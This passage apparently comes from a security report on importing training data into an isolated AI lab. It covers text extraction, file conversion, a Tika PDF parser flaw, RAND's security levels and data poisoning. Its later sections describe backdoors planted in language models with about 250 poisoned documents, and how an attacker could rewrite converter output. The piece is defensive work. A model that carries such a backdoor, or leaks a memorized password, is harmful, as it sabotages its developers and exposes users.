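Putting extracted text into fixed records only alters forbidden characters and splits long books. Extraction matters much more, because a poor tool leaves menus and cookie notices in the text, joins columns in the wrong order or drops tables. When Hugging Face built its FineWeb corpus in 2024, it trained models on Common Crawl's ready-made text and on text it had extracted from the original pages with a better tool. The ready-made text was about a quarter larger but produced a worse model. A laboratory may therefore prefer to import the full pages into its outside area and extract the text itself.

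Saving photographs again probably does little harm, since developers commonly shrink and recompress pictures when they download them. The JPEG system of Belkind and colleagues changed pixel values only slightly, but they measured image quality, not the effect on a model trained on the converted images. The direct test is to train two small models, one on the originals and one on the converted data, and compare their scores. Both runs can take place outside the isolated environment.

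Reviewers can find conversion faults by comparing a random sample of converted records with the originals. If a fault affects one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reviewers should sample each source and language separately, because a tool that works well on English news may corrupt text from Arabic forums.

### Where simple formats fit badly

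Video is the hardest case. An hour of high-definition video at 24 frames per second takes up about 537 gigabytes as raw pixels, but only a few gigabytes compressed. Keeping one frame per second at 512 by 512 pixels reduces the raw size to 2.8 gigabytes but loses most of the motion. If the model has to learn from motion, the isolated network must take in compressed video and have a decoder for it. The converter can re-encode every video with the same codec and settings, and a separate group of machines inside the network can decode the videos and pass only pixels to the training cluster. An exploit would then take over a decoding machine, which should have no access to model weights.

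Scientific data often come in formats that can hold tables, images, links and nested folders in one file. Most of the contents are arrays of numbers, so the converter can write a header with the number type and dimensions, followed by the values. The checker then multiplies the dimensions and compares the result with the length of the data, much as it would for safetensors. A measurement may be useless without its unit or calibration, so the converter has to preserve those in separate fields, which someone who understands the instrument has to define.

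Source code becomes dangerous if the laboratory runs it. Developers train models to write software partly by running programs and testing the results, and a malicious package is just as dangerous there as on any other computer. Thiergart and colleagues require confined environments with limited privileges for experiments that models write and run. Imported code that nobody has reviewed needs at least the same confinement. Code meant only for reading can go into the corpus as text, on storage where nothing has permission to execute.

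Metadata can be harder to handle than the content it describes. The PDF collection comes with tables that record each file's origin and properties. Each row stands for a web address, not a file, so the table for the first 1,000 PDFs has 1,045 rows, and one PDF appears five times. A check that expects one row per file would reject this table. The small sample tables also begin with an invisible marker that helps spreadsheet programs recognize UTF-8, while the full tables don't. The outside converter should handle these irregularities once and write bounded fields such as a date, a license code and a source number. Free-text fields, such as a PDF's title, have to pass the same character checks as any other text.

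### Flaws in the extraction software

Complicated parsers can still be attacked when they run outside the isolated network. JPL's team used Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that detects file types and extracts text and metadata from many formats, on the PDF collection. In December 2025, Tika's developers announced a critical flaw that an attacker could exploit with a specially made PDF.

The PDF contains a form written in XFA, a format based on XML. An XML entity can stand for a piece of text, the contents of a file or the contents of a web address. A parser that permits external entities, meaning the last two kinds, fetches the contents and inserts them into the document. An attacker can therefore write a form that makes the extraction machine read one of its own files, such as a list of passwords, or send a request to another computer on the same network. SecurityWeek reports that the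 flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and lists denial of service and running the attacker's code among the typical results of such flaws.

The first warning, in August 2025, attributed the problem to Tika's PDF module. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) states that the malicious file entered through that module, but the flaw and its fix were in Tika's core, so anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable. The first warning also omitted the fact that older versions kept the PDF parser in a different package. An operator could have followed it carefully and remained vulnerable for four months, so staff should test a fix by running a harmless version of the attack against their own installation.

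The usual isolation would have limited the damage even before the fix. Without a network connection, an extraction machine can't send the requests, and if it holds no passwords or keys, the attacker gains little by reading its files. In an import route, the stolen text would also travel inward with the dataset instead of back to the attacker. It could still reach outsiders later if the model memorized a password and repeated it to a user. The boundary checker wouldn't flag the stolen text, because a password file is valid text.

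### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights*. At level 5, the highest, it expects training to take place in a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network each month, apart from weights inside special tamperproof hardware. RAND allows external connections only for uses critical to production.

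RAND wrote these benchmarks to prevent the theft of model weights, so they restrict outgoing data much more than incoming data. They set no rules for formatting or scanning incoming training data. One level 4 measure is still useful for imports. It requires every connection between the protected systems and the outside to run through very simple specialized hardware, such as an FPGA, that can't execute arbitrary programs. The record checker would suit such hardware well, but a complete PDF parser would be far too complicated for it.

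RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes the same approach to facilities that run trained models. It recommends one-way data diodes, strict partitioning, as few features as possible, and mathematical proof that the most important components behave as specified. It describes such centers as possible with existing technology but too restrictive for general use. It does not cover training corpora, but the record checker is short enough to be a good candidate for the same kind of proof.

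The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published by the SL5 Task Force, requires a staging area and screening for imports. It also treats poisoned text as malicious code, so the usual rules on updates, alerts and false alarms apply. It sets stricter thresholds for training data and infrastructure code than for less risky material.

The draft doesn't call for conversion to simple formats, but the NIST catalog it builds on includes such a control, AC-4(24). Under this control, an organization parses incoming data into an internal normalized format and then regenerates the data. Adding it would protect better against file exploits than any screening threshold, and a laboratory can adopt it before the next version of the draft.

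### Poisoned text in clean records

In May 2025, IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, published joint government guidance that calls for AI data free of "malicious, unwanted, and unauthorized content". The record checker can't confirm that data meets this standard, because a poisoned document is still valid text.

An attacker may need very few documents to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tested, although earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus. The number needed also stayed nearly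 constant when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model.

The backdoor in their main experiments only made the model produce gibberish. More useful sabotage, such as adding flaws to the code it writes, might take more documents. The leading laboratories also train much larger models on far more data, so the result may not hold for them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* nevertheless reports on a study that uses this finding to argue that contaminating a rival country's training data is a low-cost form of sabotage. Publishing 250 web pages is cheap, but the attacker can't be sure that a crawler will collect them or that the developer's filters will keep them.

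Random sampling is an impractical way to find so few documents. In a set of five billion, 250 documents amount to one in 20 million. Reviewers who read 10,000 random documents would have a 0.05% chance of coming across even one of them. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 60 million, which would take two million hours at two minutes each. They would also have to recognize the document when they saw it.

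An attacker who takes over the converter can poison the data even more easily. If the operator deletes each extraction machine after 500 pages, a single malicious page could let an attacker rewrite the other 499, about twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The rewritten text would be attributed to trustworthy sites. Extracting a sample of pages a second time can reveal the changes, but the sample has to include a few pages from every batch. Checking five random pages out of each 500 would almost certainly reveal a batch that an attacker had completely rewritten. If the attacker changed only one page per batch, the same check would catch the change about 1% of the time.

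Limits on each source force the attacker to do more work. A developer can cap the number of documents from any one website, remove near-duplicates, and give new or unknown domains less weight. An attacker can respond by using 250 domains and wording each page differently, which costs more, but a small group could still afford it. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a developer can commission the examples or have people read all of them.

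Detection may also improve after the import. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require laboratories to record which detector version screened which data, so they can rescreen the data when a better detector appears. For five billion records, a log with a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte version number per record takes only 180 gigabytes. Laboratories can rescreen the copy outside the isolated environment and then need to import only a list of records to delete.

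Deleting a poisoned record doesn't help once the model has learned from it, so the training system should log the order in which it reads records and save regular checkpoints. The developer can then return to a checkpoint from before the model read that record and train again from there.
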